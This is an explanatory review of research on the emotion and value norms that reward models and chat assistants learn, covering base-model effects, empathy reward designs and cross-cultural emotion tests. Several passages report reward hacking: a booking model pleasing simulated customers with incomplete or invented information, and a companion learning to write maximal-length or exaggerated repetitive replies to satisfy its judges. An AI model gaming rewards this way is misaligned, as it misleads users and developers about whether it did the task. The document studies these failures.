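On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On negative questions, both differences reversed. All these differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap a good deal. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Llama result on a positive question would favour agency more than a randomly chosen Gemma result about 61% of the time.

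Llama-based models lean towards agency only relative to Gemma-based models. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words, which concern relationships, than agency words, which concern achievement (3.67 versus 2.33). Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

A second dictionary, based on a theory of moral intuitions, gave less clear results. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so Llama-based models ranked authority words higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing. This is hard to interpret as valuing authority and may reflect something simpler,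 such as a tendency to score those words higher whatever the question. The agency and communion result is more convincing because those differences did reverse.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

The Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models might have differed because their developers used different preference data. To check whether the underlying language models already differed, Christian and colleagues asked small versions of Llama and Gemma the same questions and ranked 82 nouns by the probability that each model gave them as an answer. On positive questions, Llama again ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on negative questions.

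They found this difference both in the versions that Meta and Google had trained to follow instructions and in the versions that were only pretrained. The pretrained result matters because reward models usually start from the instruction-tuned version, which has already learned from some human or machine feedback. If they had found the difference only in the instruction-tuned versions, it could have come from Meta's and Google's own raters.

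They also compared the language models by treating the difference between them as a reward. Training a language model to maximise *r* − β × KL ideally multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(*r*/β) and then rescales. Conversely, for any two models, there is an implied reward that would turn one into the other. Apart from a constant, this reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

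This raw ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever use. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ (*p*_Gemma + *p*_Llama) × (ln *p*_Llama − ln *p*_Gemma)

Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 50% of the time and Llama 10%. The score is 0.3 × (−1.61), or about −0.48. If Gemma gives a stray symbol a probability of one in a billion and Llama one in a trillion, the log probabilities differ by far more, but the score is almost zero.

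To test the measure, a copy of Gemma was trained to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition". When the copy was compared with the original, using the question format from the training, those ten words ranked highest. In the comparison of small Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion. The gap generally grew with model size, so it would probably persist in larger models of these families.

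Later training changes some of a base model's likeliest answers. Christian and colleagues (2025) noticed that "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" were among the likeliest answers from pretrained Gemma models, but not from the instruction-tuned versions or the reward models. Pizza is pleasant by almost any population's norms, so its disappearance suggests that later training teaches models which pleasant things belong in a serious answer.

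### How much preference data closes the gap?

To separate the base model's influence from the raters', Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data, with identical settings. They varied the data across runs, using about 77,000 pairs from Skywork in one set and between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback in the others. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored its whole vocabulary.

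With the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, and then stayed roughly the same for the last two-thirds of training. The models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

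| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap between agency and communion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely offset |
| Llama and Gemma, different training method | More than 630,000 | Still large |
| Qwen and either Llama or Gemma | 106,000 | Still present |

In these experiments, about 100,000 pairs were enough to offset most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. Many developers could obtain that many pairs, but the result isn't a general rule. The models trained on more than 630,000 pairs came from another team, whose method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. It may also preserve the base model's leanings, but nobody has tested this by training models with and without that feature.

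The researchers' exploratory runs with Qwen2.5 3B gave the strongest sign of persistence. The Qwen-based reward model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap did not narrow with the Skywork data. Its rankings also contained oddities. At the end of training, for example, its top answer to the "greatest thing" question was a fragment of "merchantability", a word common in software licences. One-token rankings can reveal general tendencies, but individual entries aren't always meaningful.

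The experiments did not test whether national culture explains these differences, and the pattern doesn't fit that explanation well. The explanation would suit Qwen, whose maker, Alibaba, is Chinese, because communion sounds like collectivism. But Google's Gemma leans towards communion and Meta's Llama towards agency, although both companies are American. The models also differ in their training text, its filtering, their size and their later training, and any of these could be responsible.

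The choice between Skywork and Unified Feedback made little difference to the gap, but it may still matter who the raters are. Neither dataset was built to represent a particular population, and AI systems supplied most of the labels in the original Skywork collection.

Research on finished language models also points to the base model. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how models balance kindness and candour when choosing what someone would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake. They trained eight versions from two base models, two feedback datasets and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model appeared to have more lasting influence than the feedback or the method. Eight versions are too few to settle the matter,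 but being tactful about a friend's cake resembles consoling a mourner more than naming the greatest thing in the world does.

### What the word rankings leave out

Psychologists measure agency and communion separately from valence. "Freedom" and "love" are both very pleasant words, so two reward models could learn the same valence norms and still rank the two words differently. For *Relations of social cognition with affective states* (2026), 948 people rated 2,650 words for warmth and competence, which are closely related to communion and agency. The database already had ratings of how positive and how negative the words are. With data like these, researchers could check whether a reward model favours communion words more than their pleasantness would predict.

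Every question in both token searches was in English and asked for the best or worst thing. A reward model might behave differently if the question were in Spanish or if a user had just described a quarrel. The 2025 study also searched for longer answers on one small model. The highest-scoring ones were ungrammatical strings about love and happiness, sometimes with emojis. They resemble the one-word results, but no assistant would write them, so they are weak evidence about real replies.

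Christian and colleagues also think the word rankings matter for assistants trained with these reward models. That is plausible, but they measured the reward models' scores and did not train an assistant on them, so they have not shown how much of the difference between "love" and "freedom" would appear in its answers.

The ten reward models are small, open ones from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no published repeat of the token search on newer ones. The closest work is *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which examined five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Those three were trained the same way from different base models. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the Llama-based version with 8 billion parameters favoured the wrong answer 31% of the time, compared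 with 24% for the Qwen-based version of the same size. The base model may explain that difference, but the test was about agreement with users, not feelings.

Fein and colleagues also found that rewards correlated weakly with how closely a reply resembled the style of particular language models. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. If one of those language models tends to write cheerful replies, part of an apparent reward for cheerfulness could be a reward for that model's style.

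The comparison of agency and communion words would be worth repeating on the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Their developers drew on a collection of tens of millions of preference pairs, hundreds of times more than Christian and colleagues used. If a Llama-based and a Qwen-based version still rank "freedom" and "love" differently, more data alone is unlikely to remove the base model's influence.

### A test with two populations

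No published study appears to compare reward scores with valence norms from several populations. In the nearest study, *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score each possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores for each question into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models' scores were closest to the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and the order of the groups by closeness was similar across models.

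This result is hard to interpret because the percentages depend on the scale of the scores. If a model gives two answers 0.2 and 0.1, the conversion yields about 52% and 48%. If it gives them 20 and 10, the conversion yields almost 100% and 0%, even though the order is the same. A model whose scores barely vary will therefore look most like the most evenly divided group, regardless of which answers that group prefers.

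A test of valence norms could avoid this by using a regression, which estimates how strongly a reward follows each population's ratings when both are in the same equation:

reward = *a* + *b*_A × (A's rating) + *b*_B × (B's rating) + *c* × (log of word frequency)

If *b*_A is clearly larger than *b*_B, the reward model follows population A's ratings more closely.

Simple correlations would not be enough to show whose norms a reward model learned. In the earlier example of twelve words, population A rated "pride" at 6 and "prayer" at 4 and population B did the reverse, but their ratings still correlated at 0.90. A reward model that followed A's ratings perfectly would therefore also seem to match B's.

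Suppose the regression finds that *b*_A is 0.6 and *b*_B is 0.2. "Pride" then scores 0.8 points above "prayer", although population B finds "prayer" more pleasant. Words on which the populations agree help to estimate the sum of the two coefficients, also 0.8, but only words on which they disagree show how that sum divides between A and B. Adding thousands of words on which they agree would therefore do little to show whose norms the reward model learned.

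Researchers would need to find enough contested words, and human ratings are a better way to choose them than text alone. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) used word vectors to compare valence in English, Polish and French, and found it largely shared. The comparisons with French mostly produced plant names, technical terms and proper names, which are probably artefacts.

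Some words will seem contested only by chance. Splitting each population's raters into two halves solves this, because one half can be used to choose the words and the other to run the regression.

The two sets of ratings also need to be equally reliable. Suppose A and B agree about every word and the reward model follows their shared view, but A's averages have a reliability of 0.95 and B's only 0.80. The regression will then make *b*_A nearly five times as large as *b*_B because A's averages contain less noise. A lexicon with many raters per word could thus look like the source of a reward model's norms only because its ratings are more reliable. Using the same number of raters and the same instructions for both populations would reduce this risk.

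Researchers could subtract each word's "worst thing" score from its "greatest thing" score, rather than use the "greatest thing" score alone. This would cancel much of the advantage of words like "sonder" that score high on both questions, and much of the penalty for words that score low on both. Averaging over Christian and colleagues' 54 questions would make the result depend less on how any one question is worded.

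Some suitable ratings already exist. Martínez and colleagues found 4,083 words rated by both Warriner and colleagues' American crowdworkers and the Glasgow participants. These words would do for a trial run, but the two groups disagree about few of them. The Hong Kong and mainland Chinese ratings that Chan and Tse compared share 9,125 words and agree less closely. Using them would require questions in Chinese, and researchers would have to check that the difference between traditional and simplified characters did not affect the scores.

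Researchers could run a more revealing test with the Mandarin ratings of nearly 5,000 words translated from Warriner and colleagues' list, because they could ask the questions in both languages. If a reward model's scores matched the Chinese ratings in Chinese and the American ratings in English, the model would have learned different norms for each language. If its scores matched the American ratings in both, it would be applying American norms to Chinese users.

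The same test could show where the norms came from. Christian and colleagues have released checkpoints from their reward model training, so researchers could run the regression on each one. The base model would be the likely source if a reward model already followed population A's norms at the first checkpoint and changed little afterwards, while the preference data would be the likely source if the model moved towards those norms during training.

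## How is empathy turned into a reward?

Most reward models learn about feelings incidentally, from preference data that also cover mathematics, code and everyday questions. Some developers instead design a reward specifically for emotional support. They have to decide what counts as good support before training starts, so somebody's norms about emotion become part of the design.

### A simulated user's next emotion

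One simple reward comes from a system for booking trains, hotels and restaurants. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, call the system LUSTER. Given the conversation so far, it writes several alternative replies, six in practice. A second program, the user simulator, takes each reply and produces the customer's next message, along with one of seven emotions: neutral, fearful, dissatisfied, apologetic, abusive, excited or satisfied. A positive emotion counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The reward compares each reply with its alternatives:

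reward = (reply's number − average of all the numbers) / standard deviation of the numbers

Suppose a customer asks for a hotel that is full, and LUSTER writes four replies.

| Reply | Customer's next emotion | Number | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises and suggests a similar hotel | Satisfied | +1 | 0.90 |
| Suggests a similar hotel | Satisfied | +1 | 0.90 |
| Asks about other dates | Neutral | 0 | −0.30 |
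| Repeats that the hotel is full | Dissatisfied | −1 | −1.51 |

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. Training makes the two replies with positive rewards more likely and the other two less likely. Asking about other dates becomes less likely even though the customer stays neutral, because the other replies did better on average. If every reply leads to the same number, the standard deviation is zero and training skips the set.

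In a version built on a small Llama model, rewarding emotion alone raised the average emotion score from 0.342 to 0.404, but the share of customers who got what they needed fell from 54.7% to 49.0%, and errors in the replies became more common. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model could please the simulated customer with incomplete or invented information. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. When they also rewarded completing the task, the success rate rose to 58.0% and the emotion score was 0.352. A version built on Phi-3.5 did not lose task success when trained on emotion alone, so the size and direction of the effect depend on the base model.

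Emotion norms enter the reward through the list of emotions and the score given to each. The seven categories don't include sadness, which makes sense for hotel bookings, but a grieving user's messages would have no accurate label. Every negative emotion scores −1, so fear counts the same as anger at the assistant.

### A simulated user with a hidden wish

RLVER, a method from the Chinese company Tencent (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), uses a much more detailed simulated user. The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays characters who each have a personality, a recent problem and one of eight hidden wishes for the conversation. For example, one character wants to hear that they were not at fault, another wants sincere praise, and a third wants someone to listen.

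After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 answers questions about what the reply expresses, whether it fits the character's wish and how the character would react. It then raises or lowers an emotion score, which ranges from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points and writes the character's next message. The reward for the conversation is the final score divided by 100, so a final score of 80 gives a reward of 0.8. Training makes the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely.

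The method worked best when the model wrote out its reasoning before each reply. This version raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, from 13.3 to 79.2 on 100 new scenarios, and cut the share of conversations that ended in failure from 76% to 9%. Without the written reasoning, the score was 61.7, and models tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you".

Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from explicit reasoning about the character. That makes the score easier to inspect, but nobody can check an invented person's feelings the way they can check a sum. The researchers also argue that the model did not hack the reward, since its scores did not rise simply because its replies got longer. That rules out one shortcut, but DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so any habit that happened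 to suit it would have raised the test score too.

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, later compared RLVER with the untrained Qwen model using three different judges. RLVER did much better under all three on the kind of test it was trained for. On EMPA, another test with simulated users, RLVER scored 26.05 and the untrained model 15.38 when the judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but RLVER scored slightly below the untrained model when the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.5. RLVER had learned something that other judges also score as support, but the improvement did not carry over reliably to a different test.

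The list of wishes is one place where an emotion norm enters RLVER. All eight wishes involve talking about the problem: analysing it, getting advice on it or expressing feelings about it. No character wants company without having to discuss what happened, although research on social support suggests that many Asians and Asian Americans benefit from that kind of company.

How openly the simulated users express themselves also shapes the norms a model learns. Wang and colleagues tried a more demanding simulator, whose users revealed less about their feelings and needs. The reasoning model trained with it scored 66.4, compared with 79.2 with the original simulator, and the model without reasoning scored 19.8, compared with 61.7. They suggest that reserved users give a weak model too little feedback to learn from. Developers therefore have a practical reason to train on expressive users who are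 fairly easy to please, but a model trained that way may have little practice with people who have learned to restrain their feelings.

### A trained judge and a reference answer

A developer can also train a judge to decide which of two replies is more empathetic. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for an AI companion from NatureSelect. The judge, a language model, receives the conversation, the companion's reply and a reference answer. It writes a short profile of the user and their preferences, then reasons about which reply suits that user better. The companion receives a reward of 1 if its reply beats the reference and 0 if it doesn't. A separate judge rewards replies that sound human.

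Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replies of varying quality and graded them from 1 to 5. The researchers used those graded 3 as the reference answers to beat. For the judge's training data, the person who had originally annotated each conversation checked Gemini's analysis and grades. The researchers did not want annotators to grade replies on their own, because they expected people to favour what they would like to hear. That worry is reasonable, but relying on Gemini makes its version of an average empathetic reply the baseline for every comparison.

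Zhang and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model, the usual kind, on the same preferences as this judge. The scalar model was more accurate on held-out examples, picking the better reply 98.0% of the time against 93.3% for the generative judge, which was scored correct only if it chose the better reply in both orders. But when they used the scalar model to train the companion, replies quickly grew to the maximum length. The better replies in the training data had usually been longer, and the scalar model had learned to reward length.

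The generative judge did not cause this problem, and its rewards rose steadily. Some of its advantage may come from its setup rather than its written reasoning. It compared replies with a reference answer and gave a win or loss instead of a continuous score. Both features also helped the scalar model. Comparing replies with a reference answer delayed that model's failure from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000.

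The reward for sounding human also failed. When prompted commercial models served as the judge, the companion learned to write passionate, repetitive speeches, one of which ended "you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that speech to be human with 95% confidence and explained that the repetition showed a person overcome by emotion. A judge that treats certain features of language as signs of strong feeling can thus reward an exaggerated imitation of it.

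In testing, the finished companion succeeded with 14 of 30 simulated users, while the model it started from succeeded with none. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge in both training and testing, so both reflected the same model's preferences. Even by Gemini's standard, the companion was weak at responding to feelings. It tended to analyse the user's problem and encourage action, sometimes before establishing any emotional connection.

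The judge's written instructions favour a different style. They call for respecting the natural flow of emotions and not pushing users toward self-improvement, so acknowledging the bereaved woman's grief would fit them better than cheering her up. They also require the companion to face a user's criticism directly. Someone who finds such directness uncomfortable might prefer a gentler change of subject, but the instructions class that as avoidance.

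The judge is supposed to adjust for such differences by inferring each user's preferences, but it may do this less well for unfamiliar users. Its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 69.0% when a different language model, Kimi K2, wrote the replies. The developers built Echo-N1 for Chinese users, and someone from another culture could differ from the training examples in more ways than Kimi K2's replies did.

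### Distance from "needs met"

Several of the same researchers later developed a reward that tracks a user's needs throughout a conversation. In the system described by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, each simulated user starts with needs on three dimensions: cognitive (to have their situation understood), affective (to have their feelings recognised) and proactive (to feel able to act). Zero on all three means that the needs are met. After each reply, a judge estimates how far it moved the user on each dimension, and the reward is the resulting reduction in distance:

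distance = √(cognitive² + affective² + proactive²)

reward = distance before the reply − distance after it

Suppose the bereaved woman starts with a cognitive need of 3, an affective need of 12 and a proactive need of 4. Her distance from zero is √(9 + 144 + 16) = 13. A reply that acknowledges her grief lowers the affective need by 3 points, to 9. The distance falls to 10.3 and the reward is 2.7. A reply that helps her plan a conversation with her manager lowers the proactive need by 3 points, to 1. The distance falls only to 12.4 and the reward is 0.6.

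The two replies make equal progress, but the first receives more than four times the reward because it addresses the larger need. The most important judgement is therefore how large each of her needs is, which the simulation sets before anyone replies. If it had given her a proactive need of 12 and an affective need of 4, the plan would have received the higher reward.

MICA also credits a reply for its delayed effects. It adds the reply's immediate reward to the later rewards, multiplying each later reward by 0.95 for every turn of delay. If a reply increases the woman's distance by 1 but the next two turns reduce it by 2 and 3, the total is −1 + 0.95 × 2 + 0.95² × 3, or about 3.6. Training compares this total with the totals at the same turn in other conversations that began the same way. It also compares the immediate reward with the immediate rewards across all the turns, and weights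 the two comparisons equally.

MICA raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on EMPA from 15.7 to 58.2 and the larger Qwen3-32B's from 68.9 to 84.2. Qwen2.5-7B gained much less on two other tests of emotional intelligence, at 1.3 and 2.7 points. When Huang and colleagues reproduced MICA with Qwen2.5-7B, the model scored only 28.11 on EMPA with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge. That is a gain of about 12 points, compared with the original 42.5, though differences in the training set-up may explain some of the gap.

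Zhang and colleagues also trained the models with three judges, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.7. The final EMPA scores differed by no more than 2.7 points, so the result didn't depend on a single judge. But all three judges used the same definition of empathy and the same simulated users, so their agreement can't show that the definition suits people with different emotion norms.

### Rubrics that change with the conversation

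A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a reply. With a fixed rubric, practical advice earns the same points at the start of a conversation as at the end. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues introduced a method called CARE, which writes a new rubric before each reply. It uses MICA's three dimensions but changes their weights and the detailed criteria under each. A language model scores the reply on every criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of those scores.

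In the example below, the rubric initially gives weights of 0.2 to cognitive empathy, 0.7 to affective and 0.1 to proactive. When the woman later asks what to do about work, the affective weight falls to 0.2 and the proactive weight rises to 0.6. The scores are invented.

| Reply | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive | Early reward | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges her grief | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
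| Plans a talk with her manager | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The program that writes the rubrics learned partly from about 1,500 example rubrics, which a language model produced from existing emotional-support conversations. It also learned from 2,800 pairs of replies. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which reply was better. Training rewarded rubrics that gave the preferred reply a higher score. Human judgement therefore influences CARE more directly than RLVER or MICA, though the majority vote can still hide a minority's view of how to console someone.

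Huang and colleagues replaced the original rewards in RLVER and MICA with CARE's rubrics and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows EMPA scores under the three judges.

| Training method | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.38 | 15.95 | 22.97 |
| Kardia-R1 (largely fixed criteria) | 11.42 | 12.72 | 11.76 |
| RLVER | 26.05 | 14.65 | 19.19 |
| MICA, reproduced | 52.10 | 28.11 | 25.42 |
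| RLVER with CARE's rubrics | 95.77 | 83.54 | 38.44 |

CARE did best under every judge, but the size of its advantage depended on the judge. Its lead over MICA was 55 points with Gemini as the judge and 13 with GPT-5.5, both American models. The comparison also changed the whole reward, so it doesn't isolate how much of the gain came from updating the rubric between replies.

In CARE, Huang and colleagues define proactive empathy as strengthening the user's "ability to move forward". They give the example of a conversation that begins with recognising feelings, goes on to understanding the conflict and ends with what to do next. Many people in distress would welcome that progression, but a mourner who wants to spend the whole conversation remembering her father may not. Whether the rubric leaves room for that depends on what the annotators considered good support and what the example conversations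 showed.

### Does good support make people feel better soon?

LUSTER's emotion reward assumes that a good reply is followed by a positive emotion. This is sensible for a hotel booking, since a customer who finds a room is usually pleased. But suppose a developer used this reward to train an assistant for the bereaved woman. The assistant writes four replies, and only one invites her to talk about her father. She answers that one with a sad memory, which counts as −1, and answers the other three neutrally. The invitation then earns −1.73 and each of the others earns 0.58, even if she was glad to be asked.

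The reward would suit people who mainly want to avoid negative feelings. It would suit people less well where they expect a mourner to stay with the grief, and the sympathy cards the German participants chose suggest that many of them do. The reward could fit poorly in any country, though, because someone who expresses sadness may finally feel able to talk.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their categories leave out mixed emotions, personality and changes in feeling over a long period. They set out to study only whether simple emotional signals can improve a booking system. The reward is relative, which offers some protection, because no reply loses points if the woman would be sad after all four. But the researchers also think the work could lead to uses such as psychotherapy, where the assumption would matter far more.

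RLVER's designers have a better answer, because their score measures more than cheerfulness. It combines the character's emotion with how engaged they are in the conversation, and it depends on the character's wish. In 127 of the 500 training scenarios, the character wants either attentive listening or deep empathy "rather than simply offering comfort". If the bereaved woman had one of these wishes, inviting her to talk should raise her score. However, the model in training is told that it is good at making a friend feel better and that its goal is to improve the friend's mood or become closer to them. DeepSeek-V3 must also decide how quickly a listening friend would help, and its decision may reflect one culture's expectations more than another's.

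MICA handles timing more directly by delaying credit, so a painful reply can still earn a high total reward if it helps later. But it still assumes that support should bring the user closer to a resolved state within one conversation. EMPA allows up to 45 turns and ends the test as a failure if the user's state worsens five turns in a row. Grief can last for months, and a person may still feel most of it after a good conversation.

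### Tests with people

LUSTER is the only one of these systems whose main results include ratings from people who used it. Mechanical Turk workers completed booking tasks and rated how they felt afterwards on a five-point scale. The average was 4.22 for LUSTER and 4.05 for a version without emotion training, with just under 100 ratings of each. Feng and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two versions or say where the workers lived. The workers also wrote much shorter messages than the simulated customers, sometimes just "Train", which is a reason to be cautious about relying on simulators for something as complicated as grief.

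The main results for RLVER, Echo-N1, MICA and CARE come from simulated users and language-model judges. One test used for MICA has questions in English and Chinese, but they are multiple-choice, so the test doesn't measure how well the model comforts people from different cultures. None of the five systems' main results compares users or raters from different cultures.

Such a comparison would be fairly easy to start. Researchers could show the same replies to bereaved people in Germany and the United States, ask how comforting each reply is, and ask again after a few days. They could then check which group's answers each reward predicts better, and whether it predicts the immediate answers better than the later ones.

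## Do finished assistants follow one culture's emotion norms?

Developers rarely release the reward models behind commercial assistants, but anyone can question the assistants. If training rewarded one culture's way of showing feelings, their answers should reflect it. Some researchers see a Western default in these answers, with assistants applying American or European norms to everyone, while others see a warm, upbeat and agreeable assistant manner that comes from training and matches no population. Assistants should be most accurate about Americans if they have a Western default, but if they have an assistant manner, they should be wrong about Americans too, in an agreeable direction.

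### A survey of social emotions

Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave six language models a survey that Salvador and colleagues had used to ask European Americans, Mexicans and Chileans how strongly they would express various emotions. The models were DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 32B and a small OpenAI model. Each prompt told the model to imagine being a human with feelings and described a persona, such as a Mexican citizen who was born and lives in Mexico. It then asked the model to rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly that person would express one emotion in one situation. Prompts for the Mexican and Chilean personas were in Spanish. The 12 emotions and four situations made 48 prompts per persona, and the researchers ran each prompt 190 times on each model, for a total of 164,160 answers.

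| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Which emotions do Latin Americans express more strongly? | Engaging | Engaging in all 6 |
| Which emotions do European Americans express more strongly? | Disengaging | Engaging in all 6 |
| Among pleasant emotions, who favours engaging ones more? | Latin Americans | European Americans in 5, no clear difference in 1 |
| Who is more expressive overall? | Latin Americans | European Americans in 3, Latin Americans in 2, no clear difference in 1 |

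The models were therefore wrong about European Americans, probably the group most discussed in their training data. A default to Western norms does not easily explain this error.

The models' error is mainly one of degree. All six models favoured friendliness and closeness over pride and self-esteem, and five favoured anger and frustration over guilt and shame, as people in both groups did. But the models' preference among pleasant emotions was much stronger than their preference among unpleasant ones. In the earlier invented example, European Americans' gaps were 0.4 points in favour of pleasant engaging emotions and 0.8 points against unpleasant engaging ones. If a model put these gaps at 1.6 and 0.6 instead, both would be in the right direction, but its average would favour engaging emotions by 0.5 points.

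After success in an exam, people in both groups expressed pride and self-esteem more than friendliness and closeness, especially the European Americans. Gemini and Qwen did the opposite when playing a European American. After a poor result, people expressed closeness to friends and family more than pride, but every model playing a European American gave all the pleasant emotions the same rating in every run.

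Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may be responsible, because it rewards models for sending positive, friendly signals to users. They did not test this explanation.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. On a 1-to-6 index of spread, the models averaged 2.79 for the American persona, while the American participants scored 4.94. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since 190 runs of one prompt lack the differences in age, job and temperament found among 190 people. The correlations are more telling, because the models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with one another but at only 0.47 with people's. The models came from companies in the United States, China and France, so a single developer's choices can't explain why they resemble one another.

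### Prompt language and answer format

When Bhattacharyya and colleagues repeated the Mexican and Chilean prompts in English, all six models matched human responses better overall. For example, Gemini and DeepSeek had rated European Americans as more expressive than Latin Americans, but gave the correct order in English. The researchers conclude that the models have learned more about these cultures in English than in Spanish. But the American persona's prompts had always been in English, so the original comparison mixed nationality with language. If a model tends to choose lower numbers in Spanish, its ratings will make Latin Americans seem reserved regardless of what it has learned about them.

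The researchers also replaced the ratings with a choice between two emotions. When playing a European American, five models still chose the engaging emotion more often, 54% to 69% of the time. Gemini chose it 45% of the time, which matches the human pattern. The preference for engaging emotions is therefore fairly robust, though slight in some models.

Results for overall expressiveness depended much more on the format. When asked which of two personas would express an emotion more strongly, four models usually chose the Latin American, as the human data suggest. Qwen and Mistral were the only two whose ratings had matched the human data, but they chose the Latin American just 2% and 14% of the time, so a researcher who used only one format would have drawn the wrong conclusion about either model.

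Making the models' answers more random did not reliably bring them closer to the human patterns. Qwen's answers varied far more at a higher randomness setting but matched the human patterns less well.

### Evidence for a Western default

Studies that ask models to predict what people in a particular country would feel provide more evidence of a Western default. For *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 400 questions from people in the United States, Mexico, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and India. At least five people in each country answered each question by choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or no particular emotion, and the researchers treated the majority answer as correct.

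One question asked how people would feel if they had not tipped a waiter. GPT-4 predicted guilt in all six countries, but most people in Germany and the Emirates said they would feel no particular emotion. For parents who arrange a marriage without asking, GPT-4 predicted anger in every country, which was right only for the United States and the Emirates. Both times, GPT-4 gave the American answer for every country, even though the prompt named the country.

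The overall scores fit a Western default less well. With English prompts that named the country, GPT-4 was right 64% of the time for Mexico, 60% for the United States, 51% for Germany and 40% for India. All four commercial models did better on Mexico than on the United States.

Germany's low score is partly due to how the German participants answered. The majority chose no particular emotion for 87% of the questions, so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten every model in the study. GPT-4 scored 51%, so on at least 36% of all the questions it attributed a feeling to Germans when they mostly reported none. Some participants may have picked the neutral option to finish quickly. If they didn't, GPT-4 expected a Western population to be much more emotional than it was, which a Western default does not explain.

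A test of newer models found a clearer advantage for English. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to name the emotion in scenarios that native speakers of seven languages had labelled. On the 1,166 text-only scenarios, 15 of the models were most accurate in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in English and 30% in Japanese. The researchers had selected scenarios for which language models predicted different emotions in different languages, so these scores are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary situations.

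A model can also seem to know little about a culture because it handles the language poorly. Google's Gemma 3 scored 30% on the Japanese scenarios with pictures when prompted in Japanese, 44% in English and 39% in Arabic. Arabic gives no information about Japanese emotion norms, so at least part of the model's difficulty must come from the Japanese prompts.

Korean evidence has the same problem. *Multilingual, Not Multicultural* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2025) adapted 1,280 English conversations about feelings to Korean life. For instance, an American might wish someone lots of birthday presents, while a Korean might ask whether they had seaweed soup that morning. On average, five models identified the speaker's emotion in 36.8% of the English conversations and 32.7% of the Korean ones. The researchers also wrote 80 conversations about *jeong*, a bond that grows through shared experience,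 and *han*, a mixture of sorrow, resentment and unfulfilled longing. Even with a Korean dictionary definition in the prompt, the models recognised *jeong* 17.7% of the time and *han* 13.5%.

Four Koreans then rated the models' replies for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Developer's country | Cultural appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | 4.64 |
| EXAONE 3.0 | South Korea | 3.71 |
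| Llama 3.1 | United States | 2.94 |
| Qwen2 | China | 2.14 |
| Mistral 7B | France | 2.04 |

EXAONE, which was trained on a large collection of Korean text, did much better than the other three small models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to cultural knowledge, arguing that models of similar size should have similar language skills. That argument is weak, because a model trained on more Korean should also write better Korean, and the rating scale included grammar. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison can't fully separate language from culture. Claude's score shows that an American developer's assistant can give replies that Koreans find appropriate.

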